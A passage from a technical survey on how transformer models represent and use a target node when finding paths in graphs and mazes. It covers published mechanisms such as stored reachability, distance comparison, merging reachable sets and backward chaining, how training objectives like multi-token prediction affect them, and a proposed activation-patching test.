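| Edge from node 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can reach target 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The network therefore selects node 3. Node 5 counts as able to reach itself, which the last step requires. If the target were 4, the first row would stay the same, the second would become 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the network would select node 2. The target therefore determines the turn, but the network uses it to read one row of a table and never steps from 5 to 3 to 1.

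Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one head can do this for any graph, with reliability as close to perfect as desired, if its vectors have slightly more entries than the graph has nodes. The head attends to the target token and supplies the row of $V$, while the feed-forward part supplies the row of $M$. Multiplying both tables by a large constant makes the model almost always choose the node with the highest total.

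A second proof addresses whether training finds such a solution, but only for a simplified model whose head always attends to the target and whose feed-forward part is a single matrix. Gradient descent keeps lowering the entry of $M$ for a current node and a next node if the current node occurs in the training paths but the next node never follows it. Entries for steps that do occur eventually stop falling. The same holds for the entries of $V$, which pair a target with a next node. Training thus separates the pairs that occur in the data from those that don't.

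### Where the learned table is incomplete

A node can lead to a target even if no training path shows it. In the simplified model, node $k$ counts as leading to target $t$ only if some training path to $t$ passes through $k$ after its start. Suppose the training data for the small graph consist only of its four edges, each as a one-step path. Only node 5 itself then counts as leading to target 5, because node 3 appears on a path to 5 only as the start. From node 1, nodes 2, 3 and 5 all get a total of 1, so the model might jump straight to 5 along an edge that doesn't exist. For node 3 to get a higher total, the training data would have to include the path 1→3→5 or another path to 5 that passes through 3 after its start.

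Jirpy also jumps to its target through walls. It can't have a stored table for a maze it has never seen, but its jumps could have a similar cause. The target itself may score highest when nothing identifies the right neighbour.

Wang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. The models had one to six layers, one to six heads and vectors of 120 numbers. Accuracy tended to fall as the graphs grew. Adding heads made little difference and adding layers helped only slightly, if at all, which suggests that vector length matters more than depth.

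In the one-layer, one-head models, nearly all the attention during path prediction went to the target, especially for graphs of 100 and 200 nodes. The researchers also extracted counterparts of $M$ and $V$ from the weights. In the 100-node graph, the large entries of $M$ matched the real edges. The entries of $V$ were high for pairs shown in the training paths, but for reachable pairs that were never shown, they were almost as low as for unreachable pairs.

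This is stronger evidence than a probe would give, because in a model this small the two tables make up most of the output. The extraction assumes, though, that the feed-forward part handles the current node and the target separately. That was a good approximation, with an average cosine similarity to the true output of 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

The larger models, even with six layers and six heads, were much less accurate in most cases when they had to join several segments of training paths to connect the start with the target. A model that searched backward along its memorized edges should have been able to join them, so these errors are evidence against backward search.

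The group also tested Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. With four blocks there are 73 arrangements, which form a graph, and the models reached nearly 100% accuracy. Here every arrangement can reach every other, so the ideal algorithm would never rule out a move. But 24 of the arrangements never occur in the middle of a training path, and the learned table gave them low scores for all targets but themselves. The table therefore follows the training paths rather than the true graph. (None of the test pairs required joining segments, so the puzzle didn't test that weakness.)

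As in Blocksworld, every cell in a maze can be reached from every other, by doubling back if necessary. Knowing which cells can reach the target would therefore not rule out any exit at a fork. A maze model would need to know which exit is closer to the target, or which one leads there without returning through the fork.

### Comparing distances between nodes

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, found a mechanism that does compare distances. Their models memorized a 200-node directed graph without cycles. The training data always included every edge, along with paths between some connected pairs of nodes.

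To find the mechanism, they reduced the model to one attention head in one layer, without a feed-forward part. The head attended mainly to the target and the current node. They then wrote a simplified version of the model that ignores all other tokens. It takes the vectors $v_t$ and $v_i$ that the head copies from these two nodes, adds them, and chooses the node whose embedding $E(k)$ matches the sum best:

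$$\text{next node} = \arg\max_k \; E(k) \cdot (v_t + v_i).$$

The simplified version solved 99.8% of 500 node pairs held out from training, and the full model solved 99.6%, a difference of one pair. On 2,000 pairs, the two produced identical paths over 75% of the time. The head's other inputs therefore hardly affect whether the model succeeds.

The formula is again a sum of one term for the target and one for the current node, but the target term, $E(k) \cdot v_t$, now tends to be lower the further node $k$ is from the target, measured by the average length of the paths between them. If the small graph had an extra edge 4→5, nodes 2 and 3 could both reach the target, and the ideal lookup algorithm would choose between them at random. The distance rule would choose node 3, which is one step from the target, while node 2 is two steps away. This explains why Khona and colleagues' models tend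 to output shorter paths than the average path in the graph.

They had expected such a sum from probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next node is $k$ splits into

$$\log P(k \mid i, t) = \log P(t \mid k, i) + \log P(k, i) - \log P(t, i).$$

The first term depends on how likely $k$ is to lead to the target. The second depends on knowledge of the graph, and for an ideal model it rules out every node without an edge from $i$. The last is the same for every $k$, so it doesn't affect the choice. In principle, the world representation and the target contribute separately, but the trained model uses the same node embeddings for both and represents the target as another point on the learned map.

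The map can be much smaller than a full table of pairs. Models with vectors of about 20 or more numbers generalized to all held-out pairs in a 200-node graph, and the change from failure to success was fairly abrupt.

### Finding an unseen route from memorized edges

Khona's models may have had help from their training paths, which overlapped with the test paths and varied in length. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, point this out and removed both aids. In their graph, many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. Given the far end of a path, the model has to output the route from the centre, and the first step is the only choice. (When the prompt supplies the graph, next-token training usually fails at this task.)

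The training data contained every edge, in both directions, and the first step toward 75% of the path ends. The model had seen the remaining paths only as separate edges, but it predicted their first step with up to 100% accuracy. The graphs had up to 50,000 nodes, with up to ten steps between the centre and the target.

If the network stored only a list of edges, it would have to step back from the end up to ten times before it could choose the first node. Such repeated lookups are very hard to learn from the final answer alone. But training had placed the end of each path closer, in the embeddings, to the first node of that path than to the first nodes of the others, so the network could choose with a single comparison. Models trained with frozen embeddings failed, which supports this explanation.

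The arrangement appeared even when the model had trained only on edges. Further training on the first step alone gave high accuracy on unseen paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues link the arrangement to the top eigenvectors of the matrix that records which nodes are neighbours. These eigenvectors reflect the graph's large-scale structure, and they dominate when one multiplies the matrix by itself to count longer routes. It is still unclear why a deep network learns them rather than a plain list of edges.

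This success is hard to reconcile with the failures on unseen combinations in *ALPINE*. Those failures may be partly due to embeddings, since every node in the proof about training has a fixed, separate one, and nothing learned about one target helps with another. But the ordinary models in that study could train their embeddings and still struggled. The reverse edges may matter more, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues found them critical in their large graphs. The shape of the graph could also matter, because separate paths are easy to keep apart in an embedding.

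The fixed embeddings can reflect only distances on the grid, so comparing them in a maze would amount to the straight-line rule. To compare distances along open passages, a maze model has to compute those distances from the prompt.

### Comparing distances in a graph from the prompt

The two-layer model that Cohen and colleagues trained on shortest paths may do this. Each prompt contains a new graph of up to ten nodes with undirected edges, as in a maze. The model uses 512-dimensional vectors and reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs it hadn't seen.

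The researchers examined the vectors that the first layer produces at each edge's closing token to find out what the second-layer heads for the current node and the target could compare. The distances between these vectors resembled distances in a spectral embedding. This is a standard way of assigning coordinates to the parts of a graph so that well-connected parts lie close together. The researchers applied it to edges rather than nodes, treating two edges as neighbours if they share a node. For the four-head model, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.92.

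From this they built an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. It compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the target, and takes the edge at the current node that comes closest to one of the target's. If the small graph's edges lose their directions, they form a chain, 4–2–1–3–5. One coordinate per edge is enough here:

| Edge | 2–4 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.58 |

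When the path is at node 1 and the target is node 5, the only edge at the target is 3–5. Edge 1–3 is 0.17 away from 3–5 and edge 1–2 is 0.99 away, so the path goes to node 3. When the target is node 4, the edges are compared with 2–4 instead, and the path goes to node 2.

The algorithm found the shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases, almost the same as the model. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and for the others the researchers raised the number until the algorithm worked. The model isn't told how many coordinates a graph needs, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Matching success rates also don't show that the algorithm and the model take the same path when several are equally short, or that they fail on the same graphs.

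Another problem is that causal masking prevents the vector for an edge early in the list from reflecting any later edge, so it can't contain the edge's true position in the graph. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. For each graph, they averaged the distances over 100 versions with shuffled edges and renamed nodes, which removes the effect of any particular order. The average may therefore look more like a spectral embedding than the vectors in any single prompt do, but the model has to solve each prompt using the vectors from that prompt.

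A test of the model's size gave some support. Representing all the edge relations should take at least as many dimensions as there are edges, and a ten-node graph can have up to 45. Models with vectors of 64 or more numbers learned the task, while one with 32 failed. The smaller model learned it when graphs were limited to 15 or 25 edges, but not when the limit was 35. Still, other mechanisms that store something about each edge would also need longer vectors for more edges.

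The model's errors fit the distance account better. It was more likely to fail when other paths were nearly as short as the shortest one, and longer paths weren't necessarily harder. Its depth also rules out a simple backward climb. If the first layer gathers the edges, only one layer is left for climbing, yet the model handles paths with many more steps. It remains to be shown how the second layer turns the attended edges into a comparison, and whether changing the edges' vectors changes the path.

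### Merging sets of reachable nodes

A network can also search a new graph without starting from the target. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained models to output only the next node on the way to a target in directed graphs without cycles. They concluded that each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and that at each layer, the position adds to its set the one stored for a node at the set's edge.

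This makes the sets grow quickly. Take a path of eight edges through nodes 0 to 8, where each node starts out with only its direct successor:

| Merging layers so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest node in the set of node 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In the second merging layer, for example, node 0's set already includes node 2, whose own set now extends to node 4. Three merging layers therefore cover the eight edges, whereas climbing one edge per layer would take eight layers. The tree model similarly joins stretches from its register tokens, but only in its last layers.

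The target can come in very late. Once the sets exist, the network only has to find the neighbour of the current node whose set contains the target. The sets themselves would be the same for any target. (The model could also store the nodes that lead *to* each node, which would allow the same doubling.)

The main model had six layers, one head per layer and vectors of 16 numbers, and handled graphs of up to 41 nodes. It had no causal mask, so every position could receive information from the whole prompt. The researchers controlled how far ahead the model had to look to tell the right branch from the others, and made all of these distances equally common in training. A model trained instead on plain random graphs, where long searches are rare, had low accuracy even at distances that occurred in its training.

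### Reconstructing the merges

Saparov and colleagues analyzed one prompt at a time, without assuming in advance which heads would do what:

1. They ran the model and recorded its activations, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, they changed each attention weight at the last token, either to zero or to the largest weight in its row. If this lowered the logit of the model's prediction enough, they marked the weight as important.
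3. They did the same in the earlier layers. A weight there was important if changing it affected either the prediction or an important weight in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, they changed one node name or position in the prompt and checked whether the match between the two tokens changed. This showed which parts of the prompt the attention depended on.
5. They linked these operations from the first layer to the last, keeping only those that they could explain by information already present and that led to the output.

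A prompt counted as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried every node on the correct path to the final position. In the trained models, almost all of the 2,000 prompts met this criterion. The method didn't find the algorithm in a model with random weights, so it doesn't find merges everywhere.

The second step also showed that attention maps can be misleading. At some layers, a token attends strongly to every other token except one, and the information comes from the one with the small weight.

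The test shows that merges occur and that the prediction depends on the attention behind them, but it doesn't show that merges are the whole mechanism. The analysis excluded operations that were neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or target, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may use other methods on some prompts. They also didn't replace a stored set with another one and check whether the output changed accordingly.

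The doubling is also an upper limit rather than a measured rate. Many merges joined sets smaller than the largest available, and the model had more layers than it needed. This may be why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps succeeded at 13 and 14 steps but not at longer searches.

### Learning fails on larger graphs

The same kind of model often didn't learn the task when the graphs were larger. For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer models from different random starting weights, using 236 million training examples. The share of models that reached at least 99.5% training accuracy fell almost to zero as the maximum size increased.

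Larger networks didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. Letting the model write out its search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but the model still struggled with larger graphs. All of these models were small and trained from scratch, and the researchers leave open whether much larger ones or a gradual curriculum would do better.

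So even if a maze model has enough layers for an efficient search, it may not learn one in training. Even a 6×6 maze has 36 cells. Jirpy could have learned to merge sets, but its good results on such mazes are no reason to assume that it did.

### Predictions that tell the mechanisms apart

These mechanisms differ in where the network attends, what probes should find at each layer, and how performance depends on path length:

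| Mechanism | Attention | Probes at successive layers | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reachability | From the path to the target token | The right exit appears without the nodes in between | No limit from depth; errors where training paths didn't show the connection |
| Distance comparison | To the target token, or to edges at the target and the current node | Distances to the target appear without the nodes in between | No limit from depth; errors where exits are almost equally close |
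| Merging reachable sets | Between nodes throughout the graph, largely independent of the target | Sets up to twice as large after each layer | Limit up to doubles with each added layer |
| Backward chaining | From the path to edges further from the target at each layer | One more node on the route per layer | Limit rises by one edge with each added layer |

The attention predictions are the easiest to check, using two prompts that differ only in the target. Under backward chaining, attention from the path position should shift to different connections, first near the new target and then farther from it in later layers. A distance comparison like the one in Cohen's model should also shift attention to connections at the new target, but without this progression across layers. A head that attends to the target token itself would have much the same attention pattern for either target, so the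 experimenter would have to examine what it copies. Small attention weights can matter too, so changes in attention need to be followed up with patching.

Probes need more care in mazes than in trees. In a tree, a backward search collects only nodes on the route, while a set of reachable nodes also includes side branches. In a maze, a backward search may include side branches too, so the clearest remaining difference is whether the collected area grows by one step per layer or by up to a factor of two. The two can also differ in position, since a search from the target can appear only at the target or later. Sets of reachable cells could already form in the connection list, though each could include only connections listed so far.

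An experimenter could test the predictions for path length by training otherwise identical models with 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers. If the first layer only gathers the connections, a plain backward climb should cover 1, 3, 5 and 7 edges. Merging could cover up to 2, 8, 32 and 128 edges, though real models would probably fall short. The test paths should fork near the start into branches of similar length and shape, so that a model can't pick the right branch using a fallback like the tree model's preference for nodes with children.

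## How the training objective affects use of the target

A network with enough layers to use its target may still never learn to use it. Training adjusts the weights to improve the scored predictions, and in path-finding the network can get many of these right without the target. In the 3×3 maze, for example, 130 of the 216 steps are forced. In a simpler graph that researchers have studied, only one step of each path depends on the target, and networks trained in the ordinary way often fail to learn that step.

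### A path that the network can mostly copy

A star graph has the shape that Noroozizadeh and colleagues used, with equally long paths leading out from the start and the target at the end of one of them. This example has two paths:

```
1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 9
1 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 6
```

The prompt lists the eight edges in shuffled order and names the start and the target. If the target is 6, the correct output is 1, 5, 3, 8, 6. Every prompt contains a new graph, whereas Noroozizadeh's models memorized a single one.

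In next-token prediction, the network predicts each token from the true tokens before it. When it predicts 3, its input already contains 5, and only one edge in the list leaves 5. The network can copy the answer from that edge, and get 8 and 6 the same way. Only the step from 1 to 5 requires the target. A network that guesses this step and copies the others gets at least three quarters of the training steps right, but only half of the whole paths when it generates them itself.

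Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found that next-token training fails on star graphs and blamed this shortcut. They called it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. Once the network can copy the later steps, training on them no longer teaches it to work out the route from the target. Only training on the first step still does, because the network can get that step reliably right only by connecting 6 with 5 through all the nodes in between.

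To address this, they replaced the true earlier path nodes with dummy tokens during training, so the network had to predict the whole path from the prompt.

### Predicting two tokens at once

A milder change has much the same effect. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave a transformer several output heads, each of which converts the network's activations into scores for a different future token. (They are separate from attention heads.) With $k$ output heads, the training loss at position $t$ is

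$$-\frac{\log p_1(x_{t+1}) + \log p_2(x_{t+2}) + \dots + \log p_k(x_{t+k})}{k},$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that output head $m$ gives to the token $m$ places ahead. With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token prediction. With $k=2$, the network at node 1 has to predict both 5 and 3, and it has to predict 3 without having received 5. In testing, only the first output head generates the path, one token at a time, so the extra heads matter only through their effect on training.

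On star graphs with two five-node paths, a model with 16 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with $k=2$ and half a million training examples. Next-token prediction stayed at 50% at every training set size tested. Larger models showed a similar difference.

Huang and colleagues then tried binary trees, which branch at every intermediate node, so the shortcut of copying the next node from the previous one no longer works. Models trained with next-token prediction learned this task, and they improved with more data and larger size. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model. Huang and colleagues conclude that its advantage can't come only from blocking the shortcut.

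The smaller gap at the upper end of the tree experiments is harder to interpret because it could partly reflect memorization. A fixed tree shape allows only a limited number of different problems, and the researchers warn that a model with about 11 million parameters might memorize them all from half a million samples.

The benefit also varies widely between tasks. On a logic problem that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy 45 conditions at once, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token prediction to 87.5% when the network predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

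### A two-layer circuit that starts from the target

To explain the difference, Huang and colleagues analyzed the smallest useful case, a star with two three-node paths and a simplified transformer with two attention layers. Suppose that the edges are 6→0, 3→6, 3→7 and 7→2, the target is 0 and the start is 3. In their format the target comes just before the start, so the prompt has ten tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 (target) | 10 (start) |
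|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Copied by layer 1 | – | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

In layer 1, every position copies the token before it, so position 10 receives the target, 0, and position 2 receives 6, the node with an edge to 0. In layer 2, position 10 attends to positions that hold the token it copied. Token 0 is at positions 2 and 9, but a learned negative weight suppresses attention to position 9. Position 10 therefore receives 6, the correct next node, from position 2 and outputs it.

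If the target is 2 instead, position 10 copies 2, finds it at position 8 and outputs 7, so the turn depends on the target. The tree model's backward chaining starts with essentially the same two operations, and its later layers repeat the second one to climb further.

This circuit covers only the first step. To analyze the next one, the researchers put 6 in the start's place at position 10, and the circuit then outputs 6 again instead of the target. The loss on that step stays high, but its gradient is almost zero, so training hardly corrects it. (One of the paper's results states that the total loss vanishes, which is true only if this step is left out.)

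### Why the two objectives push in different directions

Training on next-token prediction could in principle produce the same circuit, because some setting of the simplified network's weights implements it. The researchers attribute the failure to the path that training would have to take to reach those weights.

On a three-node path, the token two places ahead of the start is the target itself. The extra output head predicts it directly from the first layer's output, so its training signal doesn't pass through the second layer. The target is always at position 9, while its place in the edge list changes from graph to graph. The most reliable way to reduce the extra head's loss is therefore to make position 10 attend to the token before it. The first layer learns to copy the preceding token, and the second layer then only has to learn to match identical tokens.

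With next-token prediction, the first layer's training signal passes through a second layer that hasn't learned anything yet. At first, the second layer averages what all ten positions have copied. The correct answer, 6, occurs in the edge list but never at position 9, so attending to position 9 makes the correct answer slightly less likely. Training then pushes the network away from the copying that the circuit needs. In the paper's calculation, this push is about twice as strong as the push toward any other distance.

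The proof makes the strong assumptions that the first layer can attend only by relative position and that training runs in two stages, first with only the loss for the second token and then with the first layer frozen. The result for next-token prediction concerns the direction of the initial updates, so it doesn't establish where a long training run would end.

The argument also doesn't extend directly to the five-node star, where the token two places ahead of the start is 3, not the target. Multi-token prediction may help in a different way on such paths. Predicting 3 from the prompt means going back two edges from the target, one fewer than predicting 5, so the extra output head gives the network an easier version of the same problem.

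### The check in an eight-layer model

Huang and colleagues also trained standard transformers with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 25 million parameters on a million examples of star graphs, each with five paths of five nodes. Models trained to predict only the next token were 97% accurate on the training graphs but only 20% accurate on new ones, the rate expected from guessing among the five paths. Models trained to predict three tokens at once were 100% accurate on both.

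The attention maps for the difficult first step also differed. The model trained to predict the next token attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8, while the model trained to predict three tokens attended mainly to the target, in layers 3 and 4.

The researchers take this as confirmation of their two-layer mechanism, but the evidence is weaker than that. The attention maps fit a backward search, but a network that compares distances to the target could produce the same maps. The researchers also averaged the maps over all eight heads and 544 test examples, and didn't remove or patch any head. The maps are better evidence that the training objective affects whether the network attends to the target at all.

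A maze model could find its target by a similar positional rule, at least for the first step, because the maze format always puts the target three tokens before the first cell of the path. The distance from the target to the current cell grows as the path gets longer, so later steps would require another method, such as attending to the marker after the target.

### How far ahead a network learns to plan

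Other experiments suggest that the copying shortcut is only part of the problem. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models on star graphs to output only the first node after the start. The training outputs contain no later path nodes, so there is nothing to copy. They trained a separate model for each combination of branch number and depth, where depth is the number of edges from the start to the target.

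The small transformer had eight layers, one head per layer and 1.6 million parameters. Trained with next-token prediction on 100,000 graphs, it solved graphs of depth 3 perfectly with two to five branches, but not with ten. At depth 4 it did no better than guessing for any number of branches. Versions with up to 32 layers, eight heads per layer or vectors four times as long also failed at depth 4.

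The five-node stars in the multi-token experiments also have depth 4, so next-token prediction might have failed on them even without the shortcut, although those experiments used more training data. The extra output head in those experiments had to predict a node two edges before the target, the same distance as in the depth 3 graphs that the small transformer learned to solve.

The success at depth 3 limits what one can infer from the gradient argument, which implies that next-token prediction should have trouble even at depth 2. Xu and colleagues left out depth 2 as too easy. Their network had more layers and fewer restrictions than the one in the proof, and an unhelpful initial gradient evidently didn't stop it from learning.

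During training, the model first learned to output any neighbour of the start, which gives chance accuracy. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy on new graphs or began to memorize the training graphs.

The researchers also tested pretrained language models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning:

| Model | Method | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | trained from scratch | 3 |
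| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B, Qwen 3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B, GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models handled many branches much better than greater depth. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 graphs per configuration and the 32B models on 2,000. They acknowledge that more data might raise the limit. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so its result doesn't show what it could learn from training.

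Models could carry out a longer search than they could learn directly. Some models trained only on depth 5 performed above chance at depths up to 8, although models trained only on depth 6 never did better than guessing. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than its training graphs, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch, as would be expected if a backward search ended too early. Scoring only the exact next node can therefore hide a strong effect of the target.

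The small transformer's attention patterns support the same conclusion. On graphs with four or five branches, it attended to the target in early layers and then to edges progressively nearer the start. It also solved graphs with two branches, but there it spread its attention evenly over both. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may follow one branch forward and choose the other if the first doesn't lead to the target. Like the eight-layer check, this analysis uses only attention as evidence.

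### Easier decisions in the training data

Saparov and colleagues, whose models merged sets of reachable nodes, trained small transformers to search much deeper. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which mixed short and long searches. A network can learn a one-step search from the short examples and then extend it, because a longer search repeats the same operation. When every example has the same large depth, the network gets no credit for a partial search.

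Training models to write intermediate steps also solves the problem. When Xu and colleagues trained language models to write out the route backward from the target, the models learned to solve graphs of depth 20 within about 20 updates. They then trained the small transformer this way but gradually removed the written steps, starting with those nearest the target. It eventually solved two-branch graphs of depth 6 without writing any steps, so its failure at depth 4 under ordinary training wasn't due to a lack of layers. With more branches, this method mostly failed beyond depth 3.

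The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues learned backward chaining from next-token prediction alone. This doesn't rule out that objective as the main obstacle elsewhere, because the model's trees had paths of different lengths and could fork at any point along them. To choose the right branch, the model must climb one edge from the goal if the fork is just above it, two edges if the fork is one node higher, and so on. Each path can therefore contain both easy and hard decisions, and the copying shortcut doesn't work at the forks.

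This could also explain why next-token prediction did better on Huang and colleagues' binary trees than on their stars. Switching from stars to trees removes the shortcut but also adds decisions close to the target. Testing both stars of mixed depth and trees that fork only near the root could separate the two effects.

### What the proofs about learning cover

Two theoretical papers prove that transformers can learn to search graphs, but both let the network write out intermediate steps. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, a one-layer transformer finds paths in trees by first writing the route from the goal to the root. At each step, it attends to the edge whose child is the current node and outputs the parent. One attention head is enough for this. To then write the path forward, the transformer needs a second head, which detects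 that the route has reached the root and switches to reversing it.

The paper proves that gradient descent finds these solutions and that they work on new trees. The network receives each edge as a single vector containing both nodes, so it doesn't have to learn to copy a parent to its child's position. It also writes out its steps, so it can reuse the same layer for every edge instead of needing more layers. The proof therefore doesn't show that a maze model, which must choose its first turn before writing any route, would learn the same search internally.

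*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* covers directed graphs with loops and dead ends. Its two-layer network writes out a depth-first search, including backtracking from dead ends. One head in the second layer favours unvisited nodes that the current node links to. The other gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to a new node if there is one and backtracks otherwise.

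The target doesn't influence these choices and only determines when the search ends, but a network can still find it in every solvable graph this way. Maze models can't rely on this method, because they have to output the shortest path without exploring dead ends.

In the paper's deeper constructions, the target does affect the turn. A network with $L \ge 3$ layers can prefer an exit that leads to the target within

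$$1 + 2^{L-3}$$

steps of the current node. This comes to two steps for three layers and nine for six. But these are hand-built weights for a network without causal masking, and the proof about training doesn't cover them. It covers only the two-layer version, with the first layer fixed in advance and training data made by relabelling the nodes of one graph. Depth therefore determines what a network could do with the target, but neither proof shows that training a deeper network would make it look ahead.

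The paper also proves that a single layer needs far more width, attention heads or numerical precision than two layers to carry out depth-first search in dense graphs. The one-layer result for trees is consistent with this because, in that setting, the edge vectors already contain both nodes and each node has only one parent.

### Multi-step prediction in mazes

The training objective makes a large difference in mazes too. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, 2024) compared next-token prediction with MLM-U, which hides a random share of the sequence, from none to all of it, and has the network predict the hidden tokens from the rest. This trains the network to predict steps both before and after the known parts of the path. During testing, the network still generates the path one token at a time.

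Both kinds of model had 8 million parameters and trained on 100,000 loop-free mazes made by depth-first search. The scores give the share of new mazes for which the whole path was correct:

| Maze size | Next-token prediction | MLM-U |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10×10 | 45.2% | 100% |
| 15×15 | 24.4% | 100% |
| 20×20 | 20.6% | 100% |
| 30×30 | 18.8% | 93.8% |

MLM-U needed only 25,000 training mazes to solve every 10×10 maze. On another kind of 30×30 maze, with randomly placed walls, the 8-million-parameter model reached 85.5%. A published next-token model with 175 million parameters reached 70.2%, even though its training included records of an A* search.

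The models in the depth-first comparison differ in architecture as well as training objective. The MLM-U models had an encoder, which reads the known tokens, and a separate decoder, which predicts the missing ones, while the next-token models had only a decoder. An encoder usually has no causal masking, so its activations for the connections could depend on the target, which is impossible in jirpy or Stan. But Nolte also trained the encoder–decoder design with next-token prediction, and it did worse than the decoder alone. The architecture by itself therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though it might help in combination with MLM-U.

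Next-token prediction can also produce higher maze scores than these. Jirpy was trained on 5 million mazes, 50 times as many as Nolte's models, and Stan solves 96.6% of its mazes, which fit within a 7×7 grid. The amount of training data and the size of the mazes may explain much of the difference. Depth-first mazes also contain forks at many distances from the target, as trees do, so the complete failure on star graphs is a poor basis for predicting what maze models will learn.

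Nolte scored only the paths, so the results don't show whether MLM-U changes how the network represents the target. The better models could be recording the walls more reliably, using the target more effectively, or both. Testing models trained with each objective on pairs of prompts that differ only in the target would be a first step toward finding out.

### Ruling out the objective and the data

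A maze model may lack a working target mechanism because of its training objective rather than its architecture. Hallway, for example, was trained on single corridors, and a corridor with the origin partway along it is almost a star graph with two paths. The first step is the only choice, and the network can copy the rest from the connection list. Hallway gets the first step right less often than a rule that ignores the target, which is roughly the failure one would expect from next-token prediction given the star-graph results.

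The match isn't perfect, because the two sides of a corridor can differ in length and the target may be only a step or two away. Nearby targets should be easier for the network to learn from. Measuring hallway's first-step accuracy at each distance from the target would show whether it learned the short cases and failed on the long ones. Measuring its accuracy on its own training mazes would also help, since a much higher score there would suggest memorization.

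A comparison with jirpy can't identify the cause, because the two models differ in more than their training mazes. A more informative test would be to retrain hallway's architecture twice, once on the same corridors with a second output head and once on mazes with forks using next-token prediction. If either change produced turns that follow the target, hallway's six layers were sufficient and its original training was the obstacle. If neither did, a limit in the architecture would be more plausible, though training could still have missed a solution the network can represent.

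## Swapping the target inside the network

If a network uses an internal representation of its target, an experimenter should be able to redirect the path by changing that representation and leaving the prompt alone. Activation patching between two runs of the same maze with different targets would test this, the strongest of the four claims in the first section. No one appears to have published such a test on a maze transformer. The closest published cases are an agent that sees mazes as images and a large language model that moves through grids written as text.

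### Two runs that differ only in the target

The 3×3 maze from earlier is large enough to show how the test works:

```
(0,0)---(0,1)   (0,2)
  |       |       |
(1,0)   (1,1)---(1,2)
                  |
(2,0)---(2,1)---(2,2)
```

Suppose the path starts at (1,1). In run A the target is (1,0) and the correct first step is to (0,1). In run B the target is (2,1) and the correct first step is to (1,2). Both targets are three steps from the start through the maze. The two first-step cells are also equally far from each target if you count rows and columns and ignore walls, so a model can't get both turns right just by moving to the cell nearer the target.

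The test at this fork has five steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts, supplying the origin as the first cell of the path. Keep the pair only if the model chooses the correct exit both times.
2. Save the activations from run B.
3. Run prompt A again, but replace the residual stream at one position and one layer with the vector saved from run B.
4. Subtract the logit of (1,2) from the logit of (0,1). A positive difference favours the exit toward target A.
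5. Repeat this at other positions and layers, in the opposite direction (from A into B), and in many other mazes.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The difference is +3 in run A, −3 in run B, and −2 after the swap into run A. The share of the effect that the swap transfers is

$$\frac{d_A - d_{\text{swap}}}{d_A - d_B} = \frac{3-(-2)}{3-(-3)} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

Before the swap, the model gave (0,1) about 20 times the probability of (1,2). Afterwards, it gave (1,2) about 7 times the probability of (0,1). If the logit difference had only fallen to +1, the swap would have transferred a third of the effect, but the path would still have gone to (0,1). Experimenters should therefore report both the share of the effect transferred and whether the path changed direction. The logit difference also ignores every token except the two exits, so it could suggest the swap worked even if the model's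 top choice were an illegal jump straight to the target.

### What a swap at each position shows

Because of causal masking, only four positions can differ between the runs at this fork: the target token, the marker after it, the marker that opens the path, and the origin, where the model chooses its first step. In jirpy, the experimenter can swap the vector at each position before the first layer or after any of the 12 layers, which gives 52 possible swaps.

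The results of some of these swaps are fixed in advance:

| Position | When | Difference after the swap | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target token | before any layer | always −3 | nothing, as this only changes the input |
| Markers or origin | before any layer | always +3 | nothing, as these tokens are the same in both runs |
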